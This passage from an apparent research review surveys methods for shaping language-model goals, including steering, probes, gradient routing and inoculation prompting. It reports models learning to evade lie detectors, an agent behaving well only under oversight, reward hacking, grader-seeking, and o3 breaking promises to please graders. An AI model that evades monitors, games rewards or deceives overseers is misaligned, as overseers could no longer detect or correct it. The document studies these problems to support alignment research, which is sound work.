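Anthropic, which supported the research, describes it as a study of open-weights models, and there is no public sign that any developer uses capping in a product. Detection is further along than capping. Meek and colleagues note that production systems already use probes to catch misuse such as cybercrime, and Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking in real time.

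### What the probe must get right

A direction that detects a problem may be useless for correcting it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviors set off by a secret trigger) in 16 models. Steering along a direction based on an earlier probe for detecting backdoored models worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone defending against an unknown backdoor wouldn't have the trigger.

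Capping is especially vulnerable to this problem because the same direction must both detect and correct the fault. A separate gate can use a reading that has no effect on behavior, as the ambiguity probe showed, but only while that reading tracks the fault. For example, the Assistant axis tracks harm imperfectly. Angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers.

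A direction can also combine the fault with something unrelated. Meek and colleagues found that reasoning about cheating and reasoning about declining to cheat both usually come just before the model acts. They subtracted what the two had in common, but steering the model away from cheating still seemed to make it more likely to finish and submit its work.

The effect of a correction can also depend on its size. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. A direction that represents honesty near its usual range might therefore affect something else when the model is pushed far along it.

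Thresholds seem to transfer less well than directions. When Meek and colleagues moved from coding to other written tasks, their original hacking direction still reduced hacking from 42% to 28%, but they had to choose new steering settings using 91 examples. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) also found that Qwen3-32B's normal state was below the floor set for English in all 30 other languages they tested. Enforcing that floor would therefore steer ordinary answers in those languages, most strongly in the ones with the least training data. But strong steering toward the Assistant reduced harmful help by similar amounts whether they used the English direction or each language's own.

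The same reading can even change meaning within one conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) capped Qwen 3 32B only while it was writing its replies. This hardly changed the model's position on the Assistant axis while it read the user's messages, which suggests that the axis describes the user during those messages. A gate that treated those readings as signs of the model's drift could fire because of who the user was.

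A gate for a lasting goal would be harder to build than any of these. Developers trained these probes on many labeled examples of cheating, lying or playing a character, but a scheming model might give them few examples of acting on its real goal. The goal would also remain in the weights and could affect behavior in any situation the gate misses. Herbster and colleagues' honesty direction kept working after the model was fine-tuned on bad financial advice, but that training did not reward the model for getting past the gate.

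## Using internal representations to guide training

Run-time corrections leave a bad goal in the weights. Researchers can instead use what they know about a model's internals to influence which goal it acquires during training. When goals and skills share weights, this has an advantage over editing a finished model, because gradient descent can keep adjusting the skills while the goal forms. The experiments still use dispositions as stand-ins for goals, and many try to prevent emergent misalignment.

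### Preventative steering

Researchers at Anthropic proposed preventative steering in 2025 as a use for persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. Oddly, the method adds the unwanted trait to the model during training. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested it on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters:

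1. The model answers the same questions under two system prompts, one telling it to be evil and one telling it to be helpful. The researchers keep only the questions for which both prompts had the intended effect.
2. The difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers, at one layer, is the evil vector *e*.
3. During fine-tuning, they add the vector at that layer, so that *h′ = h + αe*. They used *α* = 5.
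4. After training, they run the model without the vector.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding the vector during training means the model doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data. Suppose a model fits its bad training examples best when some internal "evil" score is 5, and the score starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until they raise the score to 5. If the vector raises it to 5 instead, the weights don't need to change the score, and it returns to 0 when developers remove the vector.

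Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 5,400 examples each of insecure code and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. The table shows how often the smaller model's answers were misaligned:

| Training data | Unrelated questions, ordinary training | Unrelated questions, with vector | Training subject, ordinary training | Training subject, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
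| Legal | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Emergent misalignment fell by an average of 97%, and the answers were more coherent than after ordinary training. But the models also learned less of the bad legal, medical and security advice in their training data. This is a drawback because the advice in this experiment stands for whatever the data are meant to teach. The vector probably helped produce the advice during training, so the models gave less of it once the researchers removed the vector.

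Training with the vector interfered less with harmless learning. Models trained with it learned an arithmetic task with swapped operators about as well as other models, and they scored 48.8% on questions in Faroese, compared with 41.6% after ordinary training. All these figures come from single training runs.

The method failed in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K math problems from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector at a strength of 1, the model learned nothing, and at 5 its accuracy fell to 38%. This is probably because a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own answers, which the vector can make worse, while a model in fine-tuning imitates answers that someone else wrote. The failure is a serious limitation for controlling goals because developers use reinforcement learning to train agents to pursue outcomes.

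### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted direction during training instead of adding it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, summarize the method. Researchers first look for directions that represent the unwanted concept, either among those along which the activations vary most or among the simpler features into which they can break the activations. Throughout fine-tuning, they delete each chosen direction *v*, scaled to length one, from the activations:

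*h′ = h − v(v·h)*

The deletion is used only during training, and the model runs without it afterward. When the training data was insecure code, this method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

The deletion works by changing what gradient descent can learn. If *g* is the gradient of the loss at *h′*, the gradient that reaches *h* is *g − v(v·g)*, which has no component along *v*. Producing more of the unwanted concept at that layer can't improve the model's answers, so training doesn't push the weights to produce it.

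Drake and Eberstadt also reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code by deleting a single persona direction. How much capability the model loses depends on what the deleted direction does. When Nadaf removed a whole persona subspace during training, the model also lost the narrow behavior that the data taught.

### Why prevention can work where removal fails

Deleting the same directions from a finished model is less effective, as Nadaf found with the persona subspace. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, then deleted the model's own persona direction at the most effective layers, which cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Deleting it at every layer cut them to 3% but made the answers less coherent.

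At the start of training, a model can easily fit bad examples by strengthening a persona it already has. If researchers prevent this, gradient descent has to fit the examples in some other way, which may be much narrower. Otherwise, other parts of the network can adapt to the persona as it grows stronger, and some may learn to produce the same behavior without it. Deleting the persona's direction after training would leave those parts still able to produce the behavior. Drake and Eberstadt found evidence of this spread. When they kept only the strongest directions of the weight change from medical training, little of the misalignment remained, and it returned steadily as they kept more.

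If developers steer the wrong way and subtract 4 from the made-up evil score during training, the weights have to supply 9 to reach a score of 5, and all 9 remain when the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt saw this effect in a 7-billion-parameter model. Steering the model away from the persona while it trained on bad medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 50%, and the rate rose in all three training runs. Steering along random directions lowered the rate slightly.

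They conclude that removing a direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because it subtracted a fixed vector rather than deleting a direction. The weights can offset a subtraction by producing more of the persona, but a deletion removes however much they produce. Nadaf's deletion worked on openly bad advice.

Whether training uses the persona may depend on how freely the weights can change. Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with low-rank updates, which restrict the changes to a limited number of directions per weight matrix. With one direction, 10.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 1.3% with 64 directions and about 0.3% when every weight could change freely. They suggest that a restricted update lacks the capacity to learn insecure code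 without the persona, so training uses it. This can't be a general rule, because training on bad medical advice made 22% of answers misaligned even when every weight could change.

### Orthogonal gradient projection

Developers may also want to protect a model's skills while they teach it a better disposition. Safety training often makes models less useful, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, attribute part of it to safety updates that move the weights in directions that general skills depend on. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, removes that part of each update:

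1. Collect about 200 examples for each ability to protect. They used one set for helpfulness and one for truthfulness.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each set, which is the direction in weight space along which that loss rises fastest. Convert these gradients into perpendicular vectors of length one, and make them the columns of a matrix *U*.
3. For each safety update, compute the ordinary gradient *g* and use this in its place:

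   *g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)*

4. Recompute *U* every few steps, because the directions that matter change as the weights move.

For example, if a network has two weights and the protected skill depends only on the first, the projection changes a safety gradient of (3, 4) to (0, 4). For a small enough step, the protected losses don't change. If the safety gradient were (3, 0), the projection would reduce it to (0, 0), which is how complete entanglement would appear at that step.

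Sun and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 safety examples, first by imitation and then with pairs of better and worse answers. Higher scores in the table are better, including on the two safety tests, StrongREJECT and WildChat. IFEval tests instruction following, MMLU tests broad knowledge, and SimpleQA tests short factual questions.

| Model | Training | StrongREJECT | WildChat | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
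|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.3 |
| | Ordinary | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 0.5 |
| | Projected | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | None | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| | Ordinary | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 0.3 |
| | Projected | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 3.3 |

In Qwen, projection preserved almost all of the model's instruction following and reduced safety very little. In Llama, it preserved less instruction following and lost much of the improvement on WildChat.

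The main summary figure makes the method look better than this. Sun and colleagues report that projection raised the average gain over the untrained model from 34.0% to 42.7% in Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% in Llama. This figure averages the percentage changes on ten benchmarks, so a change from 0.5 to 3.0 on SimpleQA counts heavily. SimpleQA accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained in Qwen. Without it, ordinary training would have the higher average gain in Llama.

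The method also protects only the abilities that the reference examples cover. In a version of the Qwen experiment that used only pairs of answers, helpfulness examples alone left the SimpleQA score at 1.9. Truthfulness examples alone restored it to 3.2 but made the model worse at following instructions.

### Probes as a training signal

A more direct approach is to train a model on a probe's readings of its activations. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the interpretability company Goodfire argues for using such tools in training. Under what it calls intentional design, developers would break each update into labeled parts and choose which ones the model should learn. For example, math solutions written in pirate slang teach a model both math and the slang, and developers might want only the math.

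Goodfire's main principle is to avoid working against gradient descent. If the training data reward pirate slang, deleting the pirate direction from the gradient will eventually fail because the model will learn the slang another way. Consistent with this, Nadaf found that removing the persona from weight updates had almost no effect on misalignment. Orthogonal gradient projection also deletes part of the gradient, but in that case developers want the model to find another way, so that it learns the safety lesson without disturbing its skills.

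*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes Goodfire's main example, a project to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT. The researchers trained probes to imitate the judgments of a larger model that could search the web. When a probe flagged a doubtful claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then scored each retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning rewarded high scores. The scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text, so Gemma could raise its score only by writing different text, not merely by changing its own activations.

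The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Most of the reduction came from correcting answers at run time, and only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. The MMLU score fell by 2 points, and other benchmark scores changed by at most 1 point. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having the larger model check every answer.

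### Learning to satisfy the probe

The main objection to this approach is that a model may learn to evade the probe while keeping the trait. The model would then still misbehave, and developers could no longer use the probe to detect it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" for this reason.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, showed how badly it can go. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained a lie detector on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then simulated human raters who like deceptive answers unless the detector exposes them. An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share *p* of lies, the average lie earns

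*2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p*

With a detector that caught 57% of lies, the average lie would earn a reward of only 0.29, much less than a truthful answer. But after reinforcement learning, the model lied in 93% of its answers because it had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, it lied in only 8% of its answers.

Two other training choices had a large effect on honesty. A strong penalty for departing from the original model's behavior kept the model honest even when the detector caught only about 70% of lies. Training on a fixed set of answers, rather than on answers the model generated, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because the model had little opportunity to learn which lies the detector missed.

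*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives the best evidence on the other side. The researchers used probes as the only signal for improving behavior. If *z* is the probe's score for a token, with positive values indicating the unwanted trait, the loss for that token is

*max(0, 1 + z)*

A separate penalty kept the model close to its original behavior on ordinary requests. The first test used a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests. With the probes left unchanged, the loss fell to zero but the model remained harmful, because its activations had moved across the probes' boundaries without much change in its behavior. Updating the probes after every training step sharply reduced harmful answers.

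The same method made Qwen3-14B more honest. Its score on a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with no loss on general benchmarks. New linear probes could still detect dishonesty and harmfulness in the trained models about as well as in the originals. But the main test of these probes used prepared examples, so it doesn't show that a probe would detect a model hiding its own dishonesty.

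A probe can indicate which behavior to avoid, but not what the model should do instead. In the harmlessness experiments, the trained models almost never refused a request outright. When asked how to make a bomb, Llama gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it described as a "bomb dish". Other answers were broken text.

The two studies differ most in what the rest of the training rewarded. Cundy and Gleave's raters preferred a successful lie to the truth, so a model that evaded the detector earned more reward. In the later study, nothing else in the training rewarded dishonesty or harmful answers. A bad goal that helps a model score well would be more like the lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, so training would constantly push the model to evade the probe. Prasad and colleagues, whose probes kept working, also accept that a model might learn to evade them with further training.

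Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and keeping a different set for testing. Tools that need little compute would suit training, which runs them at every step, while developers could use slower, more thorough ones for a final test. This would help only if the two sets fail in different ways. Many current tools share assumptions about how networks store concepts, as Goodfire acknowledges, so a model that has learned to evade one may evade others too.

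### What developers must know in advance

Most of these methods require developers to know what they want to prevent. For preventative steering, developers need only describe the trait, but the model must already be able to display it on request. Otherwise, the two sets of answers will not differ. Probes need labeled examples, such as the 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers used to train the harmfulness probes. Orthogonal gradient projection needs a list of the skills to protect, but not a description of the unwanted trait.

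*BLOCK-EM* requires fine-tuning a model twice. After the first run makes the model misaligned, the method compares its internal features with the original's on 44 test prompts and uses steering to check which of the changed features cause the misbehavior. The second run repeats the fine-tuning with a penalty on those features. This is practical for a short fine-tuning run, but repeating the main training of a large model would be extremely expensive.

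Developers could also pick the wrong direction. Drake and Eberstadt compared the persona directions of models trained on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. After they corrected for directions that all activations tend to share, the cosine similarity between pairs was at most 0.27, and only 0.04 for finance and sports. Deleting the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice did not reduce its misalignment. Nadaf used directions from the original model and found much more overlap between subjects, so a persona direction extracted before training may be more general than one extracted afterward.

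A lasting goal could be harder to anticipate than any of these traits. If a model begins to seek influence because influence helps it complete tasks, developers may have no examples of the behavior and no reason to look for the internal direction that represents it until it is well established. Goodfire hopes to avoid this guesswork by having a language model with a written set of principles inspect what each training example is about to teach and decide what to discard. That would require tools that can correctly label an unfamiliar goal while it is still forming, and Goodfire says its current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviors.

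## Shaping goals through data, prompts and gradient paths

Developers can also influence a model's goals without first training a probe or finding a direction or feature inside it. In one approach, they decide in advance which part of the network will learn from which training examples, so that they can later remove the part with the unwanted goal. In another, they try to give the model an acceptable goal from the start through the prompts and documents it trains on.

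### Sending updates to a chosen region

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control where a network learns. In ordinary training, an algorithm called backpropagation works backward from the loss to find how each component contributed to it. Let *G(v)* be the signal that reaches a component *v*. Gradient routing computes it as

*G(v) = Σ α(v,u) · G(u) · ∂u/∂v*

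where the sum covers every component *u* that *v* feeds into, and *∂u/∂v* measures how much *u* changes when *v* does. The mask *α* is a number that developers choose for each connection and each training example. If every *α* is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. If an *α* is 0, no signal passes back along that connection, so the example can't change any weights through it. The masks don't affect how the network computes its answers.

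Cloud and colleagues tested this on a language model with 303 million parameters. When the next word was "California", they let the gradient pass through only one activation in the model's main stream across 13 layers. After training, that activation was also linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", though they had routed only "California". They could make the model write about California by adding a number to that activation.

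In absorption, the chosen region learns features from the routed examples, and those features also help with similar examples that nobody routed. The model then makes smaller errors on those similar examples, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same features. Absorption matters because developers can rarely label every relevant example.

### An agent with a removable goal

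In their reinforcement-learning experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed updates to separate two goals. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid, and the episode ended when it reached either the square with a diamond, which they wanted, or the square with a ghost, which they didn't. The training process could distinguish the two outcomes only if the square the agent reached was under oversight. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well under oversight and not otherwise.

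The network had two subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that set how much each contributed to the next move. When the agent reached a diamond under oversight, only the diamond expert of the two learned from the episode, and the gate learned to favor that expert. Episodes in which the agent reached a ghost under oversight trained the ghost expert and the gate in the same way. All other episodes trained the whole network normally. After training, the researchers switched off the ghost expert.

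The diamond expert beat the alternatives even when only 1% of squares were under oversight. At 5%, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight. An agent trained with ordinary rewards and penalties learned to avoid ghosts when under oversight and to head for nearby ghosts when not. Another agent, which learned only from episodes with a known outcome, never mastered the task.

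This is close to building a goal slot on purpose, but the experts probably keep the goals apart by duplicating skills, since each expert receives the whole grid and has to compute its own route. Duplication takes little compute on a small grid, but a separate copy of every skill for each goal would take a huge amount in a language model. If the goals shared skills, deleting one goal's region could damage performance on the other.

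Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the remaining part of the agent can behave coherently on its own, which is not generally true. They also acknowledge that removing one capability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it. They expect routing to lessen this trade-off but not eliminate it.

### What removal costs

Language-model experiments give a better idea of how much removal damages other capabilities, although they remove knowledge instead of goals. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. They then trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage, and on two hazardous examples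 to see whether the knowledge would return. Afterwards, the lasting damage was selective, with loss still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved on this with selective gradient masking. They reserve some attention heads and neurons in every layer as a removable region and treat each training example according to its label:

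| Label | Parts of the network that compute the answer | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | All | Removable region only |
| Other subject | All except the removable region | All except the removable region |
| Uncertain | All | All |

After training, the removable region is set to zero. The rest of the network has already been trained to work without it, so removing it should do less damage.

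They tested the method by removing knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They compared it with two training-data filters, one that left out biology articles and another that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of performance on other subjects, masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. But masking made general learning 6% slower for the same amount of computation.

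In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tested how well the method tolerates labeling mistakes by trying to remove Spanish from a bilingual model while leaving some Spanish text unlabeled. Filtering became much less effective when it missed even a few Spanish examples, whereas masking declined more slowly. Unlabeled Spanish text mostly changed the removable region, as absorption predicts. Less leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but even the largest of these is tiny. The model's English was worse after masking than after filtering.

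The removal was hard to reverse. The Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain ordinary performance, as many as a model trained without biology or related subjects. A model whose biology knowledge was edited out after training needed only 13 million. If a goal could be removed this thoroughly, it would not easily return during later training, unlike refusals, which easily returned after Glass and colleagues edited them out of the weights.

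### Can developers label a goal?

A simple classifier can recognize articles about biology by their words, but it can't identify a goal that way. The maze agent, for example, might be seeking either doors or red things. As long as every door is red, each successful episode fits both goals, so no label could send it to the correct region. A few mazes with blue doors would produce episodes that clearly belong to one goal, and absorption might then draw in the ambiguous ones. The experiment with diamonds and ghosts suggests that a small share of clear cases can be enough. But developers would have to suspect that the agent was seeking red things before they would think to include blue doors.

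Labeling is harder when the unwanted goal is to earn reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning. A model might reason that it could cheat on a coding test but that a grader would catch it, and so solve the problem properly. Its code would look the same as honest work, so a label based only on the code would miss the reward-seeking.

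A model's reasoning may reveal reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) found that two versions of OpenAI's o3 wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. It also cites an Anthropic finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Developers could use such evidence to label some reward-seeking episodes, and routing can tolerate missing labels.

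However, an episode teaches a model skills as well as motives. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes a framework in which high reward strengthens both a model's skill at a behavior and the motivation behind it. If developers routed every episode with reasoning about graders to a removable region, deleting that region would also delete the coding skills learned in those episodes. This problem doesn't arise when developers want to remove the knowledge itself, as with biology. To remove only a goal, they would have to separate the motive from the skill within a single update, which they can't do by labeling whole episodes.

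### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting doesn't change the network's structure. Developers who have to train a model on examples of bad behavior add a prompt asking for that behavior, then leave the prompt out when people use the model. For example, they might train a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The security-course requests in the original experiments on emergent misalignment had a similar effect.

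The usual explanation resembles the one for preventative steering. If the prompt already makes the bad behavior likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the prompt.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) found that models trained this way very rarely showed the unwanted traits by default, but had still learned them. After inoculated training on insecure code, the prompt "You are evil" easily brought out broad misalignment. "You write insecure code" did so to some extent, and even "You write secure code" had an effect. Prompts other than the one used in training can therefore bring back the disposition.

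These prompts are hard to identify by reading them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested two behaviors in two sizes of Qwen2.5. Prompts brought back more of the suppressed behavior when they produced activations similar to those from inoculated training. Similarity in activations predicted this better than similarity in wording or meaning. The evidence is only correlational, but developers could use activation similarity to choose which prompts to test.

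The choice of inoculation prompt also matters. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a prompt that strongly elicits the bad behavior from the model before training. Most such prompts worked well, and in a test on sycophancy, prompts that produced no more of it than usual gave no protection. However, three prompts that elicited a lot of sycophancy worked poorly as inoculation, and an example of reward hacking placed in the prompt worked well although it hadn't caused any hacking before training. On a Qwen 2 base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, none of the prompts caused any reward hacking, so this method could not distinguish between them.

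Instruction-following models can present the opposite difficulty. In the experiments in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts often failed to produce either bad advice or broader misalignment, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. Of ten rephrasings, the one that worked best told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor." Some other traits were hard to produce with any prompt. The paper therefore proposes replacing the prompt with an adapter, a small set of added weights. A prompt would be even less useful against a goal that the model doesn't yet have, because it would have nothing to bring out.

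Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that inoculation can also be useful in reinforcement learning, because it can help models with good motivations earn nearly as much reward as models that care about reward itself. If a coding test has an exploitable flaw, an honest model may decline to exploit it and score lower than a reward-seeker. If the prompt permits the exploit, the honest model can use it too, and training no longer favors the reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues consider this a partial remedy because it narrows the gap between what developers intend and what they reward.

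### Documents about how an AI behaves

Developers can start earlier still, with the text a model learns from during pretraining, its first and longest stage of training. This text includes a lot of writing about AI, much of it about AIs that turn against people, and a model may learn to behave like the AIs it reads about. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of such text. Adding more synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, weakened both effects but did not eliminate them.

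This approach has a clear advantage over goal editing when goals and skills share weights, because the disposition forms at the same time as the skills and developers don't have to separate the two afterwards. Developers also need to describe only how they want an AI to behave, not every way it might go wrong. But the evidence is limited, because misalignment scores measure only a disposition and the models were small.

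The benefit may or may not last through the long reinforcement learning that developers now use to train agents. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, focuses on a model's state just before this stage, which results from pretraining, mid-training (when developers can add chosen documents) and initial fine-tuning. The post uses a simple mathematical model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which reinforcement learning amplifies tendencies that are already strong. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen a good disposition from pretraining, but it could also strengthen a bad one that pretraining had failed to make rare.

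### Beliefs about reward

Training on documents can also change what a model believes without changing what it pursues. Højmark and colleagues used this to measure reward-seeking. They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. They then gave both a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. If *R* is how often a copy breaks the promise, the measure is

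*R(grader favors completion, leadership favors honesty) − R(grader favors honesty, leadership favors completion)*

A large positive result means the model favors the grader's preference. The documents have to describe both preferences because a model that learns only the grader's may assume that other people share it. It might then follow the grader to please those people.

The researchers used versions of o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that did not include safety training:

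| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader favored completion | Broke promise when grader favored honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader favored honesty, but usually broke it when it had learned the opposite. Its tendency to follow the grader therefore seems to have stayed the same, although a developer who saw only the first result might conclude that the documents had made the model honest.

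The trend also appeared with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more on average, although the increase varied. When two other authorities conflicted, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' choices changed comparatively little. These results apply only to coding tasks and to models without safety training, and vigji did not find the effect in Olmo 3.

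Højmark and colleagues doubt that developers could remove reward-seeking just by training on more varied tasks. Developers usually correct a wrong goal by adding training situations where pursuing it lowers the score. But a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well in those situations too.

### How reinforcement learning spreads traits

A trait can become more common in reinforcement learning even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

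*change in the average trait = Cov(w, s) / w̄*

where *s* is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, *w* is how strongly training favors that attempt, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance is positive when attempts that show the trait tend to do better than those that don't.

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in half of its attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.8, and the others earn 0.6. If training makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward, the share that involve thinking about the grader rises from 50% to about 57% in one round. This can happen even if the reward function has no term for such thinking. If the model never thought about its grader, the covariance between such thinking and reward would be zero, and training could not make the thinking more common in this way.

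The paper first tested the idea in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's quality, and the researchers constructed traits that related to quality in different ways. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany good actions and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones. The researchers then tested the equation on small language models.

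This suggests two ways for developers to resist an unwanted goal. They can make it rare before reinforcement learning, perhaps with pretraining documents, or reduce the extra reward it brings, perhaps with inoculation prompting. Neither removes the goal completely, and even a rare goal can spread if it keeps earning more reward.

### How varied training could entangle a goal again

*Physics of RL* proposes, based on a toy model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This could happen because variety reduces how much practice a model gets at habits that help in only one environment. Over 1,000 training steps, such a habit gets about 100 steps of practice if there are 10 environments, but only about one if there are 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can be practiced at every step in both cases.

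In the toy model, more varied training can still make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it starts out rarer. If initial frequency and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking becomes dominant from those where it doesn't. If real training works like this, pretraining documents that make reward-seeking a hundred times rarer would raise the variety needed for it to take over, but wouldn't rule it out. Trait Selection Decomposition, Apollo Research's method for quantifying training pressures, could help researchers test this. Teun van der Weij and colleagues have already checked the method on different reinforcement-learning pipelines.

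Variety in training environments doesn't favor bad strategies in particular. As a commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out, arithmetic is useful in many environments, and it isn't reward-seeking. A disposition to do what the user intends could also work almost everywhere. Which strategy wins would depend on how common each one is at the start of training and how much reward it earns. Reward-seeking has an advantage wherever the grader makes mistakes, because a reward-seeking model can exploit them.

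The winning strategy could become entangled with the model's skills even if the two were separate before. A model that begins each task by predicting what the grader will check may learn to use that prediction as its cue to plan, test its code and decide when to stop. Each time this earned reward, training would strengthen both the skills and the habit of predicting the grader's checks. If developers then replaced the goal of satisfying the grader with that of helping the user, the model might still be able to code but no longer use its skills at the right times. This is Shah's worry about heuristics that adapt to a search's original goal, except that here they would adapt during the training that makes the model most capable.

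Højmark and colleagues cite one result that fits this account. Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. Some of the lost reward may have come from exploiting flawed tests, so the drop doesn't prove that the model lost any useful skill. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to repeat the steering on tasks where the model can score well only by doing what the developers intended.
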